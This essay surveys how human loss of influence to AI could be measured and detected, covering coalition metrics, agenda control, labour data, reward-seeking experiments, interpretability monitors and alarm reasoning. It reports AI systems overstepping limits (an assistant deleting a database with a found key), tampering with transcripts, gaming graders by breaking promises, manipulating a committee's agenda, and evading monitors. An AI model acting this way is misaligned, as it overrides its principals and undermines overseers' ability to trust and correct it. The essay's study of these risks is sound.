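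Even a well-defined indicator needs a reference point to check it against, and Kulveit and colleagues admit that they often don't have one. A manufacturer can test a thermometer in melting ice because the ice is known to be at 0°C. Nobody knows of a society in which humans have exactly 40% of the influence, so nobody can test an index of influence that way. Changes in the index might still be informative, but they can have other causes. For example, laws were getting longer and more complicated decades before AI could draft them.

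### Counting who can decide

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026), researchers at the American policy research organization RAND, avoid some of these difficulties by asking which groups could settle a decision. They draw on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions together. In this theory, a decisive coalition is a group whose agreement is enough to settle a collective decision. It is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive.

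On a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal coalition. Any four members also form a majority, but not a minimal coalition, because three would be enough. There are ten ways to choose three people from five, so the committee has ten minimal coalitions, and each member belongs to six.

Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and who belongs to them. Suppose a committee replaces its human members, one at a time, with AI systems that can vote.

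| AI members | Minimal coalitions that are all human | Mixed | All AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

There are always ten minimal coalitions of three members, so the change shows only in their composition. With two AI members, the three humans can still pass anything they all agree on, but if one of them dissents, the other two need an AI vote. With three AI members, the two remaining humans always need an AI vote, while the AI members can pass whatever they all agree on.

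The composition of possible majorities also gives an earlier warning than a count of seats. With five seats, replacing one human reduces the number of possible all-human majorities of three from ten to four. Replacing a second leaves only one, even though humans still hold three seats.

Replacing a human member with an AI system combines two of the three routes by which Moon and Boudreaux expect AI to reduce human agency. The first is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people have a role in decisions. If two of the five people leave and are not replaced, any two of the remaining three can decide, so every coalition is still all human but is drawn from fewer people. The second is AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems gain decision-making power. If all five people stay and two AI systems join them, a majority becomes four out of seven. Only five of the 35 minimal coalitions are then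 all human, and the people need four of their five votes to act without an AI system, where they once needed three. The third route is agenda control, in which AI systems influence the outcome by shaping which options the human deciders see.

The model also has a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Any group able to decide something would have to include all of that coalition, so each of its members could block any decision and nobody outside it could affect one. Most societies are far from this because different groups make different decisions. For example, juries decide verdicts, councils decide bus routes and families decide where to live.

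Moon and Boudreaux offer the end state, a single minimal coalition, as a target for monitoring how close a society is to irreversible loss. An observer would need to combine it with the other metrics, because a human dictator is also a single minimal coalition, and so is a human committee that requires unanimity. A committee of five AIs that decides by majority has ten minimal coalitions, even though no human has a say. If all five are copies of one model and always vote alike, they are effectively a single decider, but a count based on seats would still give ten coalitions.

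More generally, the metrics describe only power under the rules. *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (Coleman, 1968), an earlier RAND paper on coalitions, warned that such an analysis can help predict behaviour but isn't enough on its own. For example, a committee of five people who approve whatever an AI system recommends still has ten all-human coalitions.

AI systems can also have power that nobody meant to give them. The Washington Stand's *When the Machine Decides* (2026), a commentary on RAND's work, describes an AI assistant at the company PocketOS that ran into a login error. The assistant found an access key in an unrelated file and, without asking anyone, used it to delete the company's main database and every backup in nine seconds. PocketOS eventually recovered the data. A list of the company's decision-makers would not have included the assistant,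 so auditors need to know what a system can do as well as its official role.

### An agenda setter with no vote

Boudreaux considers agenda control the subtlest of the three routes. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), he points out that people would not know about the options an AI system had excluded. But an agenda setter can defeat even voters who know every option, just by choosing what they vote on and when.

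Suppose five people on a town committee plan to build a clinic. An AI system without a vote proposes alternatives one at a time, and whichever plan wins each vote becomes the current plan. The system's aim is to have the town build the clinic and also buy an unnecessary software contract. These are the members' preferences:

| Members | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
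| Two members | Clinic | Clinic with contract | Library | Roads |
| Two others | Roads | Clinic | Clinic with contract | Library |
| One member | Library | Roads | Clinic | Clinic with contract |

The system first proposes spending the money on roads instead of the clinic, and roads win by three votes to two. It then proposes a library instead of roads, and the library wins by three to two. Finally, it proposes the clinic with the contract instead of the library, which passes by four to one, and the system ends the meeting. A human majority chose the winner in every vote, yet all five members prefer the original clinic plan to the final one.

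This would work even if the members anticipated it. Suppose they know one another's preferences, that there will be three votes, and that the system prefers the contract, then the library, then roads, then the plain clinic. If they reject roads in the first vote, the system can still use its two remaining proposals to get them to the library. If they accept roads, they will end up with the clinic and the contract. Four of the five dislike the library more than that outcome, so they vote for roads.

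*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) proves a general result of this kind. An agenda setter with no vote can have "dictatorial power" over a majority if the voters' preferences are manipulable, meaning that for every policy except the setter's favourite, both the setter and a majority prefer some other policy. This condition often fails. For example, if one plan would beat every other in a head-to-head vote, a setter who dislikes it can't get the committee to abandon it. But the setter may be able to stop such a plan from coming up at all.

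The system in the example also depends on being the only one who can make proposals. If any member could propose the plain clinic again, it would beat the clinic with the contract by five votes to none. The political theorist Robert Dahl made control of the agenda a requirement of democracy. He wrote that the people must have the exclusive opportunity to decide how matters reach the agenda (quoted in Carpenter, *Agenda Democracy*, 2023).

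None of RAND's three metrics would show the committee's defeat. The committee has ten minimal coalitions of three humans both before and after the AI system arrives. To address this, Moon and Boudreaux recommend that researchers design benchmarks that measure when AI systems shape which alternatives reach human decision-makers. RAND is also developing what Boudreaux calls agency audits, which would assess how a new AI model might affect human decision-making before or while organizations use it.

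An audit of this kind could test whether a filter removes options that people would have chosen. Suppose a town uses AI to reduce 200 bids for a contract to a shortlist of five. Auditors could add five random bids from the 195 rejects, without telling the committee choosing the winner which ones they were. If the shortlist reflects what the committee wants, members should rarely choose a rejected bid. If it is no better than a random selection, they should choose one about half the time.

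Suppose they choose an excluded bid in 12 of 40 contests. The filter is then excluding many bids they would have preferred, perhaps only because it predicts their taste poorly. The auditors could check whether the excluded favourites have something in common. If nearly all came from competitors of the filter's supplier, poor prediction would be a less convincing explanation.

### Telling help from displacement

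Many of the proposed indicators measure how much people use AI, but an obvious objection is that using AI can increase a person's influence. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that people who used AI to write all their code wouldn't necessarily be disempowered, and that many would welcome the help. One reply compares this to using a piano, which lets a composer write music she could never work out with her voice alone. An index that counted notes made by machines would wrongly classify pianists as displaced.

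*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that someone can lose it at one level while keeping it at a higher one. A programmer who stops writing individual lines has given up some control over details, but she keeps the control that matters more to her if she still decides what the program should do and can tell whether it does it. She would lose that too if she began building whatever the AI suggested.

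Chin and colleagues also argue that humans can lose control without any AI system gaining it. Suppose automated trading makes grain prices so erratic that farmers can no longer plan what to sow. The farmers are less able to achieve their goals, even though no AI system sits on a committee or chooses their crops. An index of who makes decisions would not show this loss.

Researchers need evidence about people to find out whether an increase in AI use is helping or displacing them. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests interviewing users and asking whether they feel disempowered. But people's overall impressions can be wrong, as with the programmers who thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Interviews should be more useful for facts that people are in a position to know, such as how many minutes a benefits officer has for each case, and whether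 her manager supported her the last time she disagreed with the software.

Boudreaux suggests tracking how often humans override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how wide a range of decisions each AI system handles. The override rate is an ambiguous measure of human influence because it can fall for opposite reasons. In this example, reviewers never override a correct recommendation.

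| | AI recommendations that are wrong | Errors that reviewers catch | Recommendations overridden | Errors that get through, as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 10% | 80% | 8% | 2% |
| This year, if the AI has improved | 2.5% | 80% | 2% | 0.5% |
| This year, if reviewers have stopped checking | 10% | 20% | 2% | 8% |

The override rate falls from 8% to 2% in both cases, but in one a quarter as many errors get through as last year, and in the other four times as many do.

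A manager can distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones by planting errors and counting how many they catch. If she plants 50, careful reviewers should catch about 40 and careless ones about 10. Airports do something similar by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. Smaller changes are much harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 70%, the manager would need to plant about 230 errors before the change and 230 after it. She must also make sure that nobody acts on any planted errors that reviewers miss.

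People who catch obvious errors may still defer to the AI when a question has no clear answer. Boudreaux says he writes down his own ideas before asking a model anything, because he worries he will tend to accept whatever it gives him. An organization could test for this tendency by having staff record their decisions before and after seeing the AI's recommendation in a random sample of cases. An officer who changes her mind mainly when the AI is right is using it well. But if she changes it in 95% of disagreements, including most of those where her first decision turns out to have been right, her approval adds little to the AI's decision.

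### What the current figures show

Labour's share of income has the longest record of any of these indicators, and in the United States it is at its lowest level yet. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports, from Commerce Department data, that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. Gross domestic income is everything people and companies earn from production, including wages and profits. The year 2026 is on track to be the first since records began in 1929 in which workers received less than half of it.

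The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) shows that total income grew at an annual rate of 4.4% after inflation that quarter, and company profits rose by $206 billion.

Other official data give different levels but a similar trend. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure fell from 63.9% at the start of 2000 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*) to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). An advocacy group's analysis, reported by Common Dreams (2026), put workers' share at a record low of 54.7% in the same quarter, but it divided by national income, which is a smaller total. Comparing that figure with the 49.6% for the third quarter would wrongly suggest that workers had lost five percentage points in three months.

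Revisions can also create or hide a change. Daily Tidings' *Oregon Paychecks Fall Behind* (2026) gave workers' share of gross domestic income as 51.0% in the first quarter, but the government revised its accounts in September, so the fall to 49.6% may partly reflect the revision. The latest figure could also be revised. CEPR's *Strong Third Quarter GDP With Some Caveats*, which covers an earlier year, notes that statisticians almost always revise income upward. If they added about 1.6% to employees' pay and nothing else changed, workers' share would return to 50%.

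Labour's share can fall while workers get richer. The St. Louis Fed's *National Income* (2026) shows that total pay and benefits rose 4.8% before adjusting for inflation, from an annual rate of $15.60 trillion in the second quarter of 2025 to $16.35 trillion a year later. Labour's share is pay per hour divided by output per hour, so it falls whenever output per hour grows faster than pay. If output per hour grew by 2% a year and hourly pay by 1%, a share of 60% would fall to about 47% in 25 years, while hourly pay rose by 28%. Workers would be better off throughout, as in the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

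AI is also only one possible cause, and the decline began long before current AI systems existed. *US workers' share of GDP falls to record low* (Sunil, 2026) lists automation, globalization and weaker unions as causes. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the economy's surprising productivity gains so far predate AI. If AI were displacing workers on a large scale, pay and hours should fall first in the jobs it does best. National figures can't show whether that is happening, for the same reason they didn't show the losses of American factory towns.

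Labour's share of income measures influence only indirectly. Pensioners earn no wages but vote in large numbers. If most citizens owned shares in AI companies, labour's share could fall far while they kept their income and some power as owners. Labour's share could also stay high while people lost influence, for example if well-paid officials approved decisions they no longer understood.

The share of code that AI writes is even harder to interpret, because it would rise whether programmers were gaining influence or losing it. The fact that some programmers held back tasks from METR's second trial is better evidence of dependence, but a carpenter might also refuse to work without power tools and still control her business. Delegated decisions and override rates are ambiguous in the same way. Boudreaux describes override rates as something RAND wants to measure, but gives no figures.

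| Indicator | If AI is displacing people | If AI is raising productivity in the ordinary way |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | Falls, while total pay stalls or shrinks | Stays steady, or falls while pay keeps rising |
| Code written by AI | Rises, and fewer programmers can explain or repair it | Rises, but programmers still choose what to build and can fix it |
| Decisions delegated to AI | Rise, and people find they can't take them back | Rise, but people regularly change or withdraw the delegation |
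| Override rate | Falls, and reviewers miss planted errors | Falls, but reviewers still catch planted errors |

In every row except the first, the indicator moves the same way in both columns, and the columns differ in whether people can still understand, correct or reverse what the AI does. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organizations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping the necessary expertise. A hospital could do this by switching off its scheduling software for one day every three months and counting how many appointments its staff can arrange without it. If they manage 90% of a normal day's appointments in one year and 60% three years later, the hospital has become more dependent on the software.

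This kind of drill largely avoids the problem of having no external reference points, because the hospital compares what its staff can do with the work it needs done. It can still give a false alarm. An accounting firm would do badly on a day without spreadsheets, but it could buy another company's spreadsheet software the next morning. So the hospital should also find out how long it would take to change suppliers, and whether any of the alternatives run on the same AI model.

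## What if the optimizer shapes the evidence, and could people inspect it instead?

The hospital can trust its drill because its own staff count the appointments. If the scheduling software kept the count, the result would be only as reliable as the software. The other methods also depend on records that the stronger party does not control, such as the Chicago retests and the files Uber had to hand over by law.

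Suppose a casino has an edge of 0.01, so that a player wins 49 rounds in 100 and loses 51. If the casino keeps the record and enters one loss in every 51 as a win, the record will show equal wins and losses. No statistical test on that record can find the edge, however long she plays. She can still detect it by counting her money, which will be about 200 stakes short after 10,000 rounds. But if the casino also holds her money and tells her the balance, she may learn the truth only when she tries to withdraw it, as Madoff's investors did.

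Some AI systems have already tampered with records about themselves. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that METR investigated the break-in and found small alterations in about 7% of the agents' transcripts it evaluated.

### Good measurements in a worsening world

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, describes how people could gradually lose every record they can trust. He starts from the difference between goals that are easy and hard to measure. A campaigner can learn by trial and error what persuades Bob to vote for Alice, because the result is soon visible, but can't learn that way how to help Bob work out whether Alice would build the society he wants.

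Machine learning makes people much better at the first kind of task. Police forces get better at reducing reported crime, and legislators get better at seeming to address problems. For a while, people notice and fix proxies that stop tracking what they want. Eventually the fixes become too complicated for human reasoning, so people hand them to systems that also learn by trial and error and also pursue an easily measured goal.

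Christiano doubts there would be a moment when everyone recognized the failure. People would really be getting richer for some time, and the appearance of prosperity would be one of the systems' goals. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the systems' goals were worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

He also considers systems that seek influence and behave well in training because that gains them more influence. He compares attempts to suppress such systems to an immune system, and says the attempts work only while the people suppressing them have some advantage in knowledge. If people promptly fix every small failure, they might see no medium-sized failure that would warn them of a catastrophe.

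Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), a later piece of fiction, is about the records themselves. AI systems design factories that humans no longer understand, so people judge the factories by their results. At first this goes wrong in obvious ways. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report nonexistent revenue. People respond sensibly. They penalize any result that later turns out to be false, audit the auditors, and add a hundred more cameras wherever one could miss something.

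These repairs work, and the systems learn to avoid anything that would lead to a report of trouble. But machines now build the cameras, the communication links and the accounting systems. An inspector who takes a factory apart finds components whose purpose she can't identify, and she has to ask another AI to find out whether the factory makes widgets or weapons. Eventually, machines disable or corrupt the sensors, and the reports stay favorable while humans lose control or die.

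People in the story do have AI auditors. Some always report that there is no problem. Others, trained to be more sceptical, always report one but say they can't demonstrate it in a way humans would understand. Neither report is evidence of whether a conflict exists, because each auditor would give the same answer either way.

The story is not a forecast, because Christiano assumed that alignment would be harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected. He thought the danger would be much smaller if the change took longer than the roughly three years he had in mind, since people would have more time to solve the problems. The assumption that machines would control every useful record is also open to doubt, because people know without a sensor when they are hungry or have lost their homes. But the people in the story are healthy and comfortable until near the end, so they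 can't learn from their own lives what the factories are for.

In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said the most likely dangerous scenarios involve a world where very few humans understand the most important domains. He told the podcast AXRP (2021) that people would eventually be unable to reverse such a change, because almost everyone active in the world, including AI systems, would not want them to.

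### Asking the AI what it knows

An AI that runs a factory probably has a good deal of information about what the factory is doing, even if no human does. People could ask the AI, but it is hard to train one to answer truthfully. Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu explained why in a 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center, where they called the problem eliciting latent knowledge.

Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. It can predict what the vault's camera will show, and its trainers want it to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" The trainers ask about many past episodes, watch the footage, and reward answers that match their own conclusions. The AI could earn that reward by reporting what it knows about the diamond, or by reporting what a human would conclude from the footage. These answers differ if a thief puts a photograph of the diamond in front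 of the camera.

More training may not make an AI report what it knows. Suppose the trainers ask 10,000 questions, and tampering fools them in 100 cases. An AI that reports what it knows will match their answers 9,900 times, while one that reports what the trainers would conclude will match all 10,000, so training favours the second. If the trainers throw out every doubtful case, both score perfectly and training favours neither.

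Christiano, Cotra and Xu also considered favouring the simpler habit. The AI has to translate its concepts into human ones to report what it knows, and the translation may become longer as its understanding moves further from ours. It needs only a model of a human to predict what a human would conclude, and that model doesn't have to grow. So favouring simplicity could select the wrong habit, much as it failed to rule out the absurd explanation of the financial adviser who recommends expensive funds.

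A developer could escape the problem with some way of checking the AI's answers that did not depend on what looked true to her.

### The case for optimism

Inshore fishers could not rerun 1986 without the trawlers, but people can run this kind of experiment on an AI system. A developer can save a model, start a thousand copies, change one detail for half of them and compare the results. The copies need not keep any record of one another's tests, so the developer can give each one the same opportunity to misbehave as if it were the first. A developer may therefore catch a rare slip in an afternoon, while an employer might need years to catch one by watching a cashier.

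Copies also provide a null model, because the developer can compare a system with an earlier version of itself or with one that differs only in what it has been told. She can rebuild its surroundings as often as she likes, which is close to the condition under which Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter can recover an agent's goal. She can also record every number the model computes on the way to an answer, whereas nobody could observe a trawler captain's thoughts directly.

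AI could also strengthen the weaker party. A household with a good AI adviser could compare its supermarket bills with those of thousands of others, and a driver's adviser could read the kind of files that took a research team to analyse. A reply to the essay *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* suggests that AI may make people more capable, as the internet did, and do so as fast as AI itself improves. In that case, people with their tools might never face a far more powerful optimizer. Trustworthy systems at each stage could help people build and check the next ones.

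In the same reply, the commenter argued that if developers look for harmful aims before any system is powerful enough to resist them, their detector must almost never fail, but it does not have to work against an intelligent opponent. The commenter would be much less optimistic if AI improved in a sudden jump rather than continuously.

*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a plan by the research organization Transluce to build one kind of adviser, an AI trained on a large number of experiments with another model. It would answer questions such as whether that model has an objective it would not disclose. The adviser would turn each question into something testable and produce data that people could use to judge its answer. There are no results yet to show how well such an adviser would work.

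### Changing what a model believes

Copying is useful only if the copies reveal their aims, but a model that recognizes a test may behave as the tester hopes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes an experiment designed to get around this problem. The experiment tests whether a model does what its users and developers want or what its grader, the automated process that scores its work, rewards. When the grader rewards what people want, the two kinds of model behave identically, so watching them can't tell them apart.

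The experiment starts with two copies of one model. The researchers train the first on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, which imply that graders reward one thing and that users or developers want the opposite. They train the second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Then they give both copies the same task. If f is a feature of the model's work, G is the grader and D is the other party, their measure is

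grader gap = rate of f when G wants f and D doesn't − rate of f when D wants f and G doesn't.

A positive gap means the model tends to side with the grader. The grader and the user both need a preference, because a model that learned only the grader's might assume that users shared it and follow it for their sake. The researchers didn't state the preferences in the model's instructions because models sometimes recognized such statements as a test.

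They applied the method to several versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. One task required the model to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, although it could finish the job only by using it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports how often it broke the promise:

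| Version of the model | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Among the copies that expected a reward for honesty, promise-keeping rose from 76% to 91% during training. Someone who had tested only those copies would probably have concluded that the model was becoming more honest. The other copies show that its honesty had come to depend much more on who was rewarding it.

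The trend also appeared in purely stylistic choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks around text in a program. The later versions sided with the grader more than the earlier ones, on average, across 14 sets of programming tasks. There was much less change in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership, so the models had not simply become more responsive to all instructions.

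To check the method, Højmark and colleagues tried it on three models they had trained to please a known party. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party every time. On the other three sets of tasks, the method showed the model trained to please users slightly favouring the grader. They think its training was too weak, which is plausible, but the method still didn't always give the expected answer on models they had trained themselves. They also tested a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained in a way that led it to cheat on programming tests. Its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

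This is a disturbance test in which the experimenter changes one of the model's beliefs. Like other disturbance tests, it requires her to guess what might influence the system, so it could miss the influence of anything other than graders, users, the model's developers or the law. The evidence for the trend comes from one training run and mostly from short tasks. The researchers had to adjust the method many times before it worked reliably, so a small gap on a new model could mean either that the model doesn't follow the grader or that the test has failed. They also worry that more capable models might detect the change to their beliefs.

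### Reading a model's internal activity

Looking inside a language model might reveal an aim that nobody had thought to test for, but its internal activity is hard to interpret because it consists of long lists of numbers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one AI model to describe such a list in words and another to rebuild the list from the description. They scored both models on how closely the rebuilt list matched the original.

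When Anthropic audited its Claude Opus 4.6 model before release, the descriptions showed that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers checked these findings with other methods. They also had AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, and agents with the new tool did better than those without it.

The score partly avoids the diamond problem because it depends on the numbers, not on whether a description looks true to a human. But it does not directly reward truth. A description could mislead its reader and still encode what the second model needed to rebuild the list. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that their training does not explicitly encourage faithful explanations, although in their tests the explanations became more informative as training continued.

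Simpler tools can also find things that ordinary testing misses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined individual neurons, the small units that make up a model. They compared each neuron in a modified model with the same neuron in the original, which could help an auditor find behaviour trained into the modified model. They also studied models trained to forget dangerous knowledge, and found that most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies attempts to cheat for reward. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in that result.

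These tools are becoming more important because models' written reasoning, one of the easiest things to monitor, may be getting less informative. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has turned from trying to understand models fully to safety work that can produce results within about 18 months. One reason is that more of the models' thinking may not appear in their written reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025).

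Tools that translate internal activity into text now support monitors that Anthropic uses in its working systems, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also warns that researchers poorly understand how well many monitoring techniques work, and that some of the most useful could become less effective as AI develops.

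Even an accurate monitor would raise mostly false alarms if the problem it looks for is rare. Suppose it flags 90% of the conversations in which a model is pursuing a hidden aim and 1% of the rest. If one conversation in 10,000 involves a hidden aim, fewer than one flag in 100 will be correct. People would need to check every flag again more carefully, and the monitor would still miss a tenth of the real cases.

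Partial visibility may also improve security less than it seems to. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* compares it to a prison where the guards begin watching one office block. The prisoners work better there, but anyone planning a tunnel digs it from the next block. Developers could make matters worse by training a model until its monitor stops raising alarms. The absence of alarms would then be another proxy, and the developers would be repeating the mistake in Christiano's story.

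### Which adviser should people trust?

A person who relies on an AI adviser to warn her about other AI systems has to decide whether the adviser's aims agree with hers, which is the same question she wanted it to answer about the others. If its developers trained it on what people found convincing, it may have learned to tell her things she would believe, whether or not they are true, as the vault's guard might.

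Consulting several advisers helps if they would fail for different reasons. Suppose an observer who puts the probability of conflict at 10% consults three advisers. Each would report a real conflict 70% of the time and would never report a false one. All three report no conflict.

| How the advisers fail | Her estimate of conflict afterwards |
|---|---|
| Independently of one another | 0.3% |
| With a 10% chance of a blind spot they all share, and otherwise independently | 1.4% |
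| Always together, as copies of one model might | 3.2% |

In the middle case, consulting more advisers could not bring her estimate below about 1.1%, because all of them might share the blind spot. Buying from different companies doesn't guarantee independence, since the companies may train their models on much of the same text with similar methods. An adviser built by a different method, or by people with opposing interests, would help her more than another copy of the first.

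She can also test advisers on cases where she already knows the answer. She can give a system a hidden aim, as researchers did for the audit agents, and see which advisers find it. This makes the problem much less circular, although an adviser that finds planted aims may still miss one that arose on its own during training.

People can check some warnings without trusting their source. Anyone could repeat Markopolos's calculation that too few index options existed for Madoff's strategy, so it didn't matter whether he was an honest citizen or a jealous competitor. If an AI adviser tells a town that its new water meters read 8% too high, the town can check the claim with a bucket, as long as it has one and somebody still knows how to use it. Reassurance is harder to check, because no single measurement can establish that nothing is wrong. People can therefore use an untrustworthy adviser's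 warnings if they can check them, but should be much more careful about relying on its silence. This approach fails in Christiano's story because the world has become so complicated that even a true warning can't be put in terms humans could check.

### Conflicts that no single model contains

Even if these methods eventually let an inspector read any model's aims perfectly, she might still miss the harm in the German petrol market. The same software raised margins at some stations and not at others, depending on whether a station had local competitors and what software they used. She couldn't learn that by reading one program more closely.

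Hiring could work the same way. Suppose each of 20 employers has a 70% chance of rejecting a competent applicant. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 reject her is less than one in a thousand. If they all use one model that gives the same verdict every time, the chance is 70%. An inspector would find the same rejection rate at each employer in both cases, and would find no goal in the model of keeping her out of work.

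The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe doesn't require any one model to have harmful goals. Christiano says his concern about influence-seeking applies whether the reasoning happens inside one computer or across an economy of interacting agents. Conflicts of this kind depend on prices, laws and rivals' decisions as well as on any model's goals.

Researchers could also run many copies of the pricing software in a simulated market and vary how many stations used it, much as Anthropic varied the agents in Project Deal. This might reveal a danger before it harmed real drivers. But the simulation would have to include how drivers, regulators and new competitors responded, and researchers can't copy them as they can the software. To learn whether people are losing in the real market, someone still has to measure what happens to them, using records that the market's software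 does not produce.

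## If the signs appeared, would people agree on them and act?

Someone who takes that measurement and finds that people are losing still has to convince others. Markopolos failed to do so with his memorandum on Madoff, and the inshore cod fishers failed for years. One person with good evidence can sell her shares or change her supplier, but changing a technology that a whole economy uses takes agreement among people who have seen different evidence and trust different sources.

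### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 AI systems for a conflict of aims, and 50 of them (5%) have one. Her test catches 80% of the real conflicts, which is 40 systems, but it also flags 10% of the 950 harmless systems, which is 95. Of the 135 flagged systems, only 40, or about 30%, have a conflict.

A different starting estimate would lead to a different final estimate. This table shows what three people should believe after one, two and three alarms about the same system, if the tests are independent.

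| Estimate beforehand | After one alarm | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 39% | 84% |
| 5% | 30% | 77% | 96% |
| 20% | 67% | 94% | 99% |

One alarm widens the gap between the most and least worried people's estimates from 19 to 60 percentage points, even though both reason correctly. Two more alarms narrow it considerably.

They converge because they agree about how reliable the test is. But suppose the alarms come from a rival supplier, and an official thinks the rival would also accuse 60% of harmless systems. One alarm should raise his estimate only from 5% to 6.6%, and three only to 11%. If he thinks the rival would accuse any system, no number of accusations should change his estimate.

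Jedlička expects disagreement about AI to last, partly because financial interests shape much of the debate. He also thinks AI provokes unusually strong feelings because many people see it as intruding on abilities they considered uniquely human. Even if people agreed, they could be wrong. He points out that when a company lays off workers, the political effect depends more on whom the public blames than on whether AI was the cause.

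Even people who privately agree may do nothing if each believes she is alone. One driver who boycotts petrol stations that use pricing software achieves nothing, so she has little reason to start unless she expects thousands of others to join her.

### Acting on a 30% chance

People often have good reason to act on an alarm that is probably false. If p is the chance of a real conflict, L is the loss that acting would prevent and C is the cost of acting, then acting pays on average when

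p × L > C.

At a 30% chance, L has to be only about 3.4 times as large as C. For £2 million, a town whose water supply runs on AI could keep enough engineers to run the supply by hand. If the system's aims conflicted with the town's, those engineers would save the town £20 million. At a 5% chance of conflict, the expected saving is £1 million, which is less than the engineers cost. After an alarm, it rises to £5.9 million, and the town should pay. A councillor who put the chance of conflict at 1% before the alarm would put the expected saving at only £1.5 million after it, and could reasonably vote against paying.

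If the town acts on ten such alarms, it will spend £20 million and save about £59 million. But about seven of the alarms will be false, and residents who remember them may ignore later ones.

Page (1978), as described by the US National Academies, weighed the harms and probabilities of false alarms against those of misses. He argued that when the possible harm is many times greater than the possible benefit, regulators may need only a reasonable suspicion of danger, rather than evidence that harm is more likely than not.

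This resembles the precautionary principle, under which regulators should not wait for proof of harm before they act. Sunstein (2002), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the strongest versions of the principle give no guidance, because every option, from inaction to strict regulation, carries risks. For example, a hospital that gives up its scheduling software to stay independent may have to cancel operations. Sunstein accepts that it can make sense to spend money to guard against a small chance of disaster, as governments do with terrorism, but he objects to considering the risks on only one side. The formula can account for this objection if C includes any harm that acting would do.

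Even when acting is worthwhile overall, the people who would pay for it tend to resist. One reason, according to the first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), is that the costs of prevention are usually tangible and immediate, and it is clear who will bear them, whereas the costs of doing nothing are vaguer, more widely spread and later.

If the council makes the software's supplier pay the £2 million, the supplier has a strong reason to hire lawyers and lobbyists. It may also sincerely believe that the alarm is false, as about 70% of such alarms are. The expected saving of £5.9 million comes to £59 for each of the town's 100,000 residents, and few people will spend their evenings at council meetings for that amount.

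Resistance can also come from people who stand to lose nothing. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* describes scientists who wait for very strong evidence before they accept that something causes harm. That standard suits a scientific journal, which can usually wait, better than a council that has to make a decision.

### How often have alarms been false?

Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that somebody had called false alarms and concluded that only four were. Their review addresses critics' claim that precaution leads to a great deal of needless regulation. It was published as *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's second *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013).

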